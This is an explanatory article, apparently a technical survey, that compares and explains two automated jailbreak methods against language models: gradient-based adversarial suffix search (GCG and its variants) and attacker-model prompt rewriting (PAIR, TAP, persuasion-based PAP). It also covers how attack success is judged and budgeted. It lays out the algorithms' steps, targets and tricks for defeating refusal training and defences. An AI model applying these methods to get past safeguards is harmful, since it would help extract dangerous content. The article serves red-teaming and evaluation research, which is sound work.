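# Adversarial suffixes (GCG) and prompt rewriting by language models: two jailbreak methods compared and combined

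## Refusal training, jailbreaks and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that release such models as chatbots also train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play scenarios. In 2023, two research groups published ways to automate this.

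*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the founding method of suffix search. GCG uses a model's weights to search for a short string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model comply when an attacker appends it to a request. A few months later, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the founding method of prompt rewriting. In PAIR, a second language model rewords the request in ordinary prose, receives the reply, and tries again.

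Published findings on which of the two methods works better, and against which models and defences, depend heavily on how each research group counted its successes. The same is true of findings on whether a hybrid attack, which uses both methods on the same request, beats either one alone.

### Tokens and refusals

A language model works on tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

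p(passage | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Alder is an invented chatbot whose developers have trained it never to explain conjuring tricks. When someone asks how a magician makes a coin vanish, Alder gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 as the first token and "Sure" a probability of 0.01. If the next two tokens of a helpful opening after "Sure" have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the whole opening has a probability of 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.004, or one reply in 250. Most chatbots choose their tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, Alder always chooses the most likely token, so it always refuses. At higher temperatures, it will occasionally answer the same question.

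As Zou and colleagues describe, the chat software places the user's question inside a larger prompt, after the developer's instructions and before a marker that starts the model's turn. An ordinary attacker controls only the question.

Refusal comes from a second round of training. The first round uses enormous amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable. Developers then fine-tune the model, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A variant called RLAIF uses another AI model to compare the replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the comparisons without first training a separate reward model. In Alder's case, any of these methods would make "Sorry" more likely and "Sure" less likely, but none necessarily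 removes what the model knows about coins. Zou and colleagues call such training a "repair", after the fact, of models that can already produce the harmful content, which is roughly why jailbreaks are possible.

Developers also add filters that check the request before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. A commercial chatbot may have both refusal training and filters, and an outsider often can't tell which one produced a refusal.

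### What the attacker can see

GCG requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, because an attacker needs them to compute gradients. Gradients estimate how a small change to the input would change the probability of a chosen output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer has access to those of a closed model.

PAIR needs only black-box access. It sends and receives text, so both the attacker model and the target model can be used through an ordinary paid API.

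In a middle case, the interface returns the log probabilities of a few likely tokens along with the reply. The public leaderboard of *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) labels this "logprob access" and lists under it an attack that combines a hand-written prompt with random search. The attacker has no gradient, but can change a suffix at random and keep the change if it makes "Sure" more likely. Suffix search can therefore work without the model's weights, as long as some number shows whether the last change helped.

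When an interface returns only text, an attacker can still use GCG against a closed model by transfer, preparing a suffix on an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues tried this on commercial chatbots in the original GCG paper. Prompt rewriting can be run directly against the closed model, which probably explains some of its popularity in tests of current closed models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models using only their text replies. The four families of attack included PAIR and a related tree-based method, but no suffix search.

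### The test requests

Researchers mostly draw their harmful requests from a few public sets.

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to test GCG, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, 110 of which come with an image.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to catch models that refuse everything.
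- SORRY-Bench, from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, has 440 requests spread evenly over 44 topics, plus 20 rewordings of each, such as slang, misspellings and translations.

These sets overlap. AdvBench supplied 18% of JailbreakBench, and HarmBench together with an earlier competition supplied another 27%. AdvBench also contains near-duplicates, so Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a subset of fifty requests with these removed. Some sets also contain requests that no sensible policy would forbid, so a model that answers them hasn't failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a set whose "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps.

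### Judges

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge records at least one success within the allowed budget. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. JailbreakBench (Chao and colleagues) defines the attacker's task as finding an input for which the judge, given the harmful goal and the model's reply, returns "true", so which inputs count as jailbreaks depends on the judge.

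Suppose a tester asks Alder 100 questions about conjuring, each with some attack applied, and collects one reply to each. Fifty replies are refusals, 22 ramble or answer a different question, 13 give a vague hint, and 15 explain the trick properly. For these same replies, a lenient judge that looks only for refusals reports a success rate of 50%, while a strict judge that requires a working explanation reports 15%.

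Much early work on GCG used a lenient judge, which counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of set phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list of about thirty entries, which includes "Sorry", "illegal", "OpenAI" and even "Hello!". This judge counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a fully compliant answer as a refusal if the answer mentions in passing that the requested act is illegal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens a tester lets the model write can shift success rates under phrase matching by up to 30%.

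For JailbreakBench, three experts labelled 200 replies to jailbreak prompts, and Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples. The phrase list matched the labels 56% of the time and misclassified 64% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks. The open-weight model Llama 3 70B, given suitable instructions, matched the labels 91% of the time. Researchers still use phrase lists because they cost nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one as its main measure for about 215,000 replies, though it also reports results from a language-model judge.

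Stricter judges assess whether the reply is useful. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a refusal zero and rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c). The reply's score is then (s + c − 2)/8, which ranges from 0 to 1. Usefulness matters because jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable, so it may comply but give a useless answer.

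A graded score still needs a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses a classifier from the StrongREJECT project, counts scores of at least 0.65 as successes, and sets aside those between 0.35 and 0.65 as borderline.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of the better judges on 400 replies that people had already labelled. The best was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels 92% of the time and wrongly counted 6% of failed attacks as successes. The StrongREJECT rubric came second, matching just under 90% of the labels. JADES had an advantage because its own developers compiled the replies, but it also came first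 on a second set built by a rival judge's developers.

Even among strong judges the rule for combining them matters a great deal. Franco showed suspected successes to a panel of five language models and kept every vote. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 10.39% of attempts count as jailbreaks if one vote is enough, and 1.37% if all five must agree. The order of the models moves too. Opus 4.8 is the weakest of the three when one or two votes suffice, and Claude Fable 5.1 is the weakest under every stricter rule. (Franco's rates are shares of attempts. A request that he tried under six disguises enters the sum six times, which makes his figures hard to set beside rates per request.)

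For a comparison of GCG with prompt rewriting, the real trouble is a judge whose errors fall unevenly on the two. Chouldechova and colleagues put it in a formula. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of single tries, the judge will on average report

reported rate = (true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

Suppose two attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the real successes from either. It also wrongly counts 5% of the first attack's failures as successes, and 25% of the second's. The reported success rates would be 22% and 38%, and the difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

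Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes benefit from this because they confuse the model into giving replies that look compliant. The figures that Nguyen and colleagues report for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, suggest the opposite. By phrase matching, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 34%. Under the StrongREJECT criteria, PAIR fell to 8% and GCG to 18%, which reversed their ranking. I would give the exact gap little weight if the ranking had not flipped, because the results come from fifty requests and a single run, and the judge had several final replies to score from PAIR but only one from GCG.

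### Budgets

The budget is the number of tries, the number of revision rounds and the amount of computation the attacker is allowed for each request. More tries raise the success rate even if no single try is more likely to succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

A tester can't predict from a one-try success rate how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Suppose each of the 100 questions about conjuring has a 5% chance of getting a proper explanation out of Alder. The success rate is then about 5% with one try per question and 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, with twenty. If instead 80 of the questions never work and the other 20 each work a quarter of the time, the success rate is still about 5% with one try, but only about 20% with twenty.

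Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successes, the measured success rate with twenty tries per request will be 33%, even against a model that always refuses.

Some published comparisons have given one method many more tries than another. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported success rates of 89% for a method of varying the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG. The first method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

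Repeating a request is therefore a serious baseline. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 fifty unaltered harmful requests a hundred times each, at a temperature of 0.8. Half the requests got at least one successful reply under the StrongREJECT criteria, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. A method that uses dozens of tries should beat this baseline before its success is taken as evidence that the method works.

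GCG and PAIR also use different kinds of resources, so giving them the same number of queries or the same computing time would not make their budgets equal. In the comparison that Chao and colleagues ran for the PAIR paper, PAIR could send the target model at most 90 prompts per request, while GCG used about 256,000 evaluations. GCG's evaluations run on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no provider can see or block them. PAIR's prompts go to the target itself, and each also requires running the attacker model and the judge.

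## How gradient search finds an adversarial suffix

A GCG suffix has a fixed number of tokens, twenty in the original experiments. The search starts from filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and swaps one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. There are hundreds of thousands of possible swaps at each step, so the attacker uses the model's gradients to pick a few hundred promising ones, tests them, and keeps the best.

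### What the search minimises

The attacker begins by writing the target string, the words with which the model should open its reply. For the question about the vanishing coin, it might be "Sure, here is how a magician makes a coin vanish". If x is the request, s the suffix and t₁ to t_H the tokens of the target string, the loss is

L(s) = −log p(t₁ … t_H | x, s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s) − log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) − …

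The goal is to find the suffix of the chosen length with the smallest L(s). Alder gave its helpful opening a probability of 0.004, which is a loss of 5.5 (using natural logarithms). A suffix that raised the probability to 0.5 would lower the loss to 0.7, and one that raised it to 1 would lower the loss to zero.

Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of the answer because they expected that to be enough, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues. A complete answer makes a poor target. A request has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker wrote may be unlikely for this model. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first word is too loose, because a suffix that amounted to "Never mind, tell me a joke" would make "Sure" very likely without getting the model to answer the request. The target string therefore repeats the request.

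An attacker can't lower this loss by applying ordinary gradient descent directly to the suffix's tokens. Gradient descent makes a long series of tiny adjustments, but each position in the suffix must hold one whole token, such as "lamp" or "river". The method works against image classifiers because a pixel's brightness can change slightly.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an attacker with access to the weights can adjust those numbers as finely as they like. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) calls the results soft tokens and uses them as an upper bound on what a suffix of real tokens could achieve. Soft tokens can't be typed into a chat window, so an older method, PEZ, rounds the adjusted embeddings to the nearest real tokens at every step. This rounding seems to lose most of what the adjustment gained. When Zou and colleagues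 tried to make Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, produce 100 harmful strings word for word, PEZ managed none of them and GCG managed 88.

Nor can the attacker simply try everything. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 suffixes of length twenty.

### One step of GCG

GCG compromises by using the gradient to suggest swaps and then testing the suggestions on the real model. One step goes as follows.

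1. Write the token at each suffix position as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, containing a 1 for the token that is there and 0 everywhere else. The model computes the embedding as a weighted sum over this list. A weighted sum also works for fractional weights, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry, and a single backward pass through the network yields all of them.
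2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens whose entries are most negative. These are the tokens that the gradient predicts would lower the loss most.
3. Draw a batch of B candidates at random. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed: pick a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
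5. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, and start again.

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write out the prediction behind the second item. If E_old and E_new are the embeddings of the present token and its possible replacement, then

L(after the swap) − L(now) ≈ (E_new − E_old) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. This is a straight-line approximation. It is accurate for very small changes to an embedding, and replacing one word with another is not a small change.

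In the 2023 experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens, k was 256, B was 512 and the search ran for 500 steps. With Llama 2's vocabulary, there are 20 × 31,999, or about 640,000, ways to change one token, though the true number is somewhat smaller because GCG normally excludes tokens with unusual characters. The shortlists cut this to 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps. GCG tests 512 of those at each step, which is a tenth of the shortlisted swaps and less than a thousandth of all swaps. A full run takes 500 backward passes and 256,000 loss evaluations, and the loss evaluations use nearly all the computing time.

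Most of these parts existed before. An earlier method called AutoPrompt also shortlists tokens by gradient and tests them, but it picks one position first and tests the whole batch there, whereas GCG spreads the batch over all positions. With the same number of evaluations, GCG made Llama 2 reproduce 57% of the harmful strings exactly, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. The gap was much smaller on the easier task of getting the model to comply with an instruction, where GCG succeeded in 56% of cases and AutoPrompt in 45%.

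Descriptions of the last item differ slightly. In Zou and colleagues' published algorithm, the best candidate in the batch replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, describe a search that always continues from the lowest-loss suffix found so far.

### An example small enough to do by hand

Birch is an invented model with a vocabulary of four words: fern, moss, ivy and oak. An attacker wants Birch to reply "moss" and may append two words to the prompt. In place of an embedding with thousands of numbers, each word has just one: fern is 0, moss is 1, ivy is 3 and oak is 5. Birch adds the number of the first suffix word to twice the number of the second. The loss for the reply "moss" depends on this total:

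loss = 0.2 + (total − 5)² / 10

The attacker starts with "fern fern". The total is 0, so the loss is 2.7, and Birch replies "moss" with a probability of e^(−2.7), or about 7%. At this point the slope of the loss is −1: each unit added to the total should lower the loss by one unit, if the slope stays the same. The one-hot gradient is therefore (0, −1, −3, −5) at the first position and (0, −2, −6, −10) at the second. These are the predicted and true results of all six possible swaps:

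| New suffix | Total | Predicted loss | True loss | Chance of "moss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moss fern | 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 17% |
| ivy fern | 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 55% |
| oak fern | 5 | −2.3 | 0.2 | 82% |
| fern moss | 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% |
| fern ivy | 6 | −3.3 | 0.3 | 74% |
| fern oak | 10 | −7.3 | 2.7 | 7% |

The swap ranked first by the gradient is "fern oak", with a predicted loss of −7.3. The loss can't be negative, so this prediction must be wrong. The swap actually leaves the loss unchanged, because the total goes from below 5 to equally far above it. The best swap, "oak fern", is only third in the gradient ranking. The prediction is nearly right for "moss fern", where the change is small.

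The swap the gradient ranks highest is the least useful one on the list, but GCG uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. With k = 2, the shortlist at each position is ivy and oak, which leaves four candidates. Suppose GCG randomly draws a batch of three, "ivy fern", "fern ivy" and "fern oak". Their true losses are 0.6, 0.3 and 2.7, so GCG moves to "fern ivy".

That is a large improvement, but changing either word of "fern ivy" alone makes the loss worse, even though "oak fern" and "ivy moss" both reach 0.2. A search that never accepts a higher loss would stop here. A real suffix has far more possible swaps, but the search can still get stuck, and a second run from another random draw may finish with a different suffix and a different loss.

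### Better guesses and cheaper ones

If the gradient only has to fill a shortlist, a rough estimate may be enough. Ciosek and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state halfway through a forward pass, which avoids the backward pass. They left the rest of GCG unchanged and still computed each candidate's true loss.

On 320 HarmBench requests, success rates hardly moved. They went from 17.2% with computed gradients to 19.4% with predicted ones on Llama 2, from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 5.0% to 4.4% on the newer Qwen3-4B, all well within the margin of error. The predicted version got through between 1.5 and 3 times as many requests in the same time. (The paper's headline gain of 532% belongs to a different attack, one that alters embeddings directly, and there the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.)

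The saving depends on first training a predictor, and each new target model needs a new one. Ciosek and colleagues trained the HarmBench predictor on 16,640 examples, which they made by running ordinary GCG on 80 other requests. Their runs were short, at 25 steps. Against Llama 2, a random suffix worked on 8.1% of the requests with no search, so the search added little in those 25 steps. Predicted gradients look useful for someone who wants to attack one model thousands of times, but they don't make GCG any stronger.

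In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) tried to get more out of the gradient. They followed GCG for 1,000 steps and noticed that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient entry was positive, meaning that the token was pushing the loss up. Because candidates at other positions were mostly wasted, their version draws only from positions with positive entries. It also changes several tokens at once. Success against Llama 2 rose from 54% to 74%, and the search ran up to 1.5 times as fast. An earlier variant that also changes several tokens per step, but without the new selection rule, reached 72% in the same comparison. Most of the gain in success may therefore come from changing several tokens at once.

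A third change is to move the optimised tokens, since the loss does not require them to come after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, placing the tokens either before or after the request, and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

| Target model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
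| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 91% |

With 100 requests, only the differences for Qwen2.5 and Mistral are larger than chance would easily produce, and they point in opposite directions, so the better position seems to depend on the model. Eddoubi and colleagues also moved finished strings to the other end of the request and counted a success if either placement worked. This raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99% for strings optimized as prefixes, but it changed the figures for Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 by only one point. The combined figure overstates the effect of moving the string because the attacker gets two tries. A developer who tests only suffixes can still underestimate a model's vulnerability, as with Qwen2.5, where the conventional attack succeeded 45% of the time and a trivial variation succeeded 60% of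 the time.

### One suffix for many requests

So far, each suffix has been optimised for one request. Zou and colleagues also wanted a universal suffix, which an attacker could compute once and append to any request. The algorithm is nearly the same, but it optimises a single suffix to minimise the sum of the losses for several requests, each with its own target string. To build the shortlist, it rescales each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients together.

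Zou and colleagues found that introducing the requests gradually works better. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all those before it. To cover several models as well, the attacker adds their losses to the sum. The gradients can be added only if the models divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise the entries in one model's gradient do not correspond to those in another's. Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna, and later a related family called Guanaco, to make the suffixes they tried on commercial chatbots.

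Against Llama 2, one universal suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 88% of them and on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Surprisingly, suffixes tailored to individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time. One possible reason is that the universal algorithm checks that the suffix works before adding another request, while the single-request version uses only the loss. The universal suffix's advantage may not be very robust, since Liao and Sun measured 23% for a universal suffix and 20% for tailored ones on 30 randomly chosen requests, using a stricter pair of judges.

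Some suffixes are universal, meaning they work on many requests, even though they were optimised for only one. Ben-Tov and colleagues made more than 1,000 single-request suffixes for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 and tried them on other requests. Most worked on over 2% of these requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The loss doesn't reward success on other requests, so two suffixes with the same loss can differ greatly in value to an attacker.

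### Why a low loss is not yet a jailbreak

GCG's loss measures how likely the model is to begin its response with one particular opening, but the attacker wants a useful answer. The model produces one without the other more often than the early results suggested.

Liao and Sun plotted every candidate from a GCG run on one request against Llama 2. Suffixes with lower loss generally succeeded more often, but some failed, and at every step GCG had discarded successful candidates with higher loss. In a similar pilot, *Don't Say No* (2024) sampled 50 suffixes at intervals during 500 steps of GCG. Neither the most successful suffix overall nor the most successful one at the last step had the lowest loss.

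One cause is that the loss is a sum over all the target tokens. Suppose Alder's target string has twelve tokens. With suffix A, "Sure" has a probability of only 0.02, but each of the eleven tokens after it has a probability of 0.99, given the tokens before it. The loss is 3.9 + 0.1 = 4.0. With suffix B, "Sure" has a probability of 0.6 and each later token 0.7, so the loss is 0.5 + 3.9 = 4.4. GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But with suffix A, Alder will almost always begin with "Sorry" and never reach the eleven easy tokens. With suffix B, it begins with "Sure" more often than not, and the attack can still succeed if the rest of the sentence differs from the attacker's wording.

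Liao and Sun found this pattern in low-loss suffixes that had failed. The model ranked the first target token far down, but the later ones at or near the top. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not solve the problem. Trying every suffix that GCG had generated along the way, rather than only the one with the lowest loss, helped much more, raising success on 30 requests to Llama 2 from 20% to 77%. They then used the successful suffixes to train a model that writes new ones.

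The 77% should be discounted because it allowed well over 100,000 tries per request, where the default allowed one, and each try gives a judge another chance to err. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, a follow-up from the same group, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported that one of the two judges often counted replies as successful jailbreaks when they had no real harmful content. They still endorse the general conclusion that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak, and the plots support it even without the 77%.

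A second kind of failure has become more common in newer models, which may open with the words the attacker wanted but then not provide what was asked for. Alder might reply, "Sure, here is how a magician makes a coin vanish: he spends it." In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks by hand. The attack failed about 90% of the time against each of four models, but in different ways. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 nearly always produced the opening and followed it with something incomplete, off the subject or sarcastic. Across the models, suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more of these empty replies, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

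Zhu and colleagues tested whether a better optimiser would help by writing the target string into the model's reply themselves and letting the model continue from there, a technique known as prefilling. Prefilling forces the loss to zero. It eliminated refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG, so even a perfect search for that target string would have failed most of the time. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that prefilling worked better when a GCG suffix was also present, so successful suffixes must also affect the model in some way that the loss does not measure.

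The wording of the target string can also make the search needlessly hard. Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here", not "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target string, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. They then automated the choice of opening by having models without refusal training propose candidates. They kept those that the target model was fairly likely to produce and that led to complete answers when prefilled. With these openings, GCG's success rate against Llama 3 rose from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the search could change the whole prompt instead of just a suffix.

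Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, gave up the fixed target altogether. Their complaint is that the usual loss is inconsistent: an attacker can keep improving it without getting any closer to a jailbreak. In one of their examples, standard GCG gave the desired opening a probability of over 60% against an early Gemma model, which then completed the sentence harmlessly. They instead maximise the expected score that a judge R gives to the model's own replies y:

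maximise E[R(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x, s)

The attack can't average over all possible replies, so at each step it scores up to four and compares each score with the average of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their differences from the average of the other two are +0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. The search then looks for a token swap that makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely, in proportion to these differences. GCG's usual loss is the special case with only one reply, the target string, which always gets the maximum score.

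With everything else in GCG unchanged, the new objective roughly doubled the success rate on HarmBench against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The gain was largest against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to divert its internal processing when harmful content begins to form. Success there rose from 2% to 50%. An attack that optimises a judge's score may also exploit the judge's mistakes, so some of the gain could be spurious, though probably not all of it. Tests with standard GCG alone would have made the defence look almost immune to suffix search, but the low success rate was due to the attacker's choice of target.

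Akar's version of GCG targets the model's internal activations instead of a string. Researchers can steer a model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed vector to these activations while it writes, and Akar searches for a suffix that produces nearly the same activations from the input alone. In a test where the behaviour was answering in German, a suffix reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly. The other test behaviour was not refusing harmful requests, and the suffixes did well at avoiding refusal phrases but much less well under HarmBench's stricter classifier. Zhu and colleagues found the same gap with the ordinary loss, so changing the search target doesn't automatically close it.

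### Models that reason first

A fixed opening such as "Sure, here is how…" suits a model that starts its answer straight away. Many newer models first write out their reasoning between two markers, often several hundred tokens of it, and answer only after the second marker, so this opening is an unnatural way for them to begin.

The attacker could instead target the start of the answer, but the answer's probability depends on the reasoning before it, which changes with every suffix. To compute the true loss of 512 candidates, the attacker would have to generate 512 full chains of reasoning at every step, whereas ordinary GCG needs only one quick pass per candidate.

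Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they used GCG to test a small model (1.5 billion parameters) that they had trained to reason about whether a request was safe. They judged it infeasible to target the answer, so they placed the target string where the reasoning should begin, hoping the model would skip its reasoning and write the harmful answer there.

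Some replies contained a harmful answer where the reasoning belonged, then the closing marker, and then a second answer that was safe. Others opened with the target string and immediately turned into a refusal. In a third group, the model produced reasoning that never ended and never reached the harmful content. Only 69% of replies under GCG contained the closing marker, compared with almost 100% under PAIR, so the attack did disrupt the reasoning. The model still avoided giving harmful content in 93% of the replies with the marker and 84% of those without it, so GCG's success rate was about 10%.

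That figure depends on a scoring rule. If a reply had a closing marker, Kim and colleagues judged only what came after it, so a harmful first answer followed by a safe second one counts as a successful defence. This makes sense for a product that hides the reasoning from the user, but if the user can read it, the attacker would already have the harmful answer.

The low success rate is also only weak evidence that reasoning protects a model against suffix search in general. Kim and colleagues point out that a longer search or a better target string could succeed more often. They suggest targeting the first lines of a chain of reasoning that leads towards a harmful answer, which would at least resemble something the model might write.

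## How an attacker model rewrites a prompt

In prompt rewriting, the attacker model does the work that gradients do in GCG.

### The PAIR loop

The attacker model starts with instructions that state the goal, suggest a general approach and give a few examples. In Chao and colleagues' 2024 version of PAIR, one conversation then goes as follows.

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, together with a short assessment of how the last attempt went and what to change.
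2. The target model receives the candidate prompt and replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns a score.
4. If the score counts as a success, the search stops and returns the prompt. If not, the prompt, the reply and the score go into the attacker model's conversation history, and the loop starts again.

Only the attacker model has a memory of earlier rounds. If Alder refuses to explain the vanishing coin, it receives the next prompt as if from a new user.

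PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each for at most three rounds. They differ because the attacker model picks its words partly at random and because there are three sets of instructions, which suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks against Vicuna. When Chao and colleagues removed the self-assessment, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. When they instead removed the examples from the instructions, it fell to 76%, so some of PAIR's success comes from advice that people wrote in advance.

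The search is wide and shallow because most successes came in the first or second round. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped as the attacker model kept repeating itself. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with TAP, a branching version of PAIR. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1.

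PAIR's success rate would fall from round to round even if every revision made the prompt slightly better, because easy requests succeed early and leave the search, so later rounds contain only the harder ones. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that the feedback does almost nothing, or that PAIR is no better than sampling 30 rewordings. A proper test would compare revised prompts with the same number of fresh ones on the same requests.

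### What a score tells the attacker, and what a gradient does

GCG searches strings of a fixed length by changing one token at a time, while PAIR searches the prompts that the attacker model is likely to write, given its instructions and the conversation so far. In one step, PAIR can move the whole request into a different setting, which GCG could do only by changing dozens of tokens at once. But PAIR will almost never find the gibberish strings that GCG finds, because a language model gives them a negligible probability.

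The methods also get different information from each try. The judge in the 2024 version of PAIR returns only pass or fail, while TAP uses a scale from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a success. Suppose an attacker tries two prompts on Alder at temperature zero, and the probability that the response opens with "Sure" is 0.001 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second. Alder refuses both times, so both prompts score 1, and the scores don't show which prompt is closer to working or how to improve either one. GCG's loss would show that the second is much closer, since "Sure" contributes 6.9 to the loss for the first prompt and 1.2 for the second. The gradient would also estimate, in a single pass, how every possible token swap would change the loss.

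The score is more useful once the target model starts to answer. If Alder replies that the magician makes the coin vanish by spending it, GCG's loss may be close to zero, but a judge that assesses the whole answer would score it 2.

The attacker model also reads Alder's reply. If Alder refuses on the grounds that magicians keep their methods secret, the attacker model can leave magicians out of the next prompt. A gradient can't provide a reason like this, though a weak attacker model may not make much use of it.

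### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's separate conversations into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes four variations of each remaining prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards any variation in which the original request has changed. The target model answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. This continues for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no discarding.

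TAP therefore spends more of its budget on prompts that have already made some progress. Mehrotra and colleagues tested each part of TAP on 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | Success rate | Average prompts sent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No check for off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching, 40 repetitions | 48% | 33.1 |

Branching raised the success rate more than the off-topic check did, and the check cut the number of prompts sent to the target by more than half. The last column excludes calls to the attacker model and the evaluator, so it leaves out the computation used to write prompts that TAP discards. GPT-4 both guided the search and decided what counted as a success, which may have inflated all three success rates. Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled TAP's and PAIR's replies by hand and found a similar advantage for TAP.

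### Other ways to find a new wording

PAIR's attacker model has to devise most of its tactics itself. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead supplies a list of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as expert endorsement, flattery and time pressure. In its method, persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), a model rewrites the request with one named technique at a time. If an attempt fails, the attack moves to another technique without using the failed attempt to shape the new wording.

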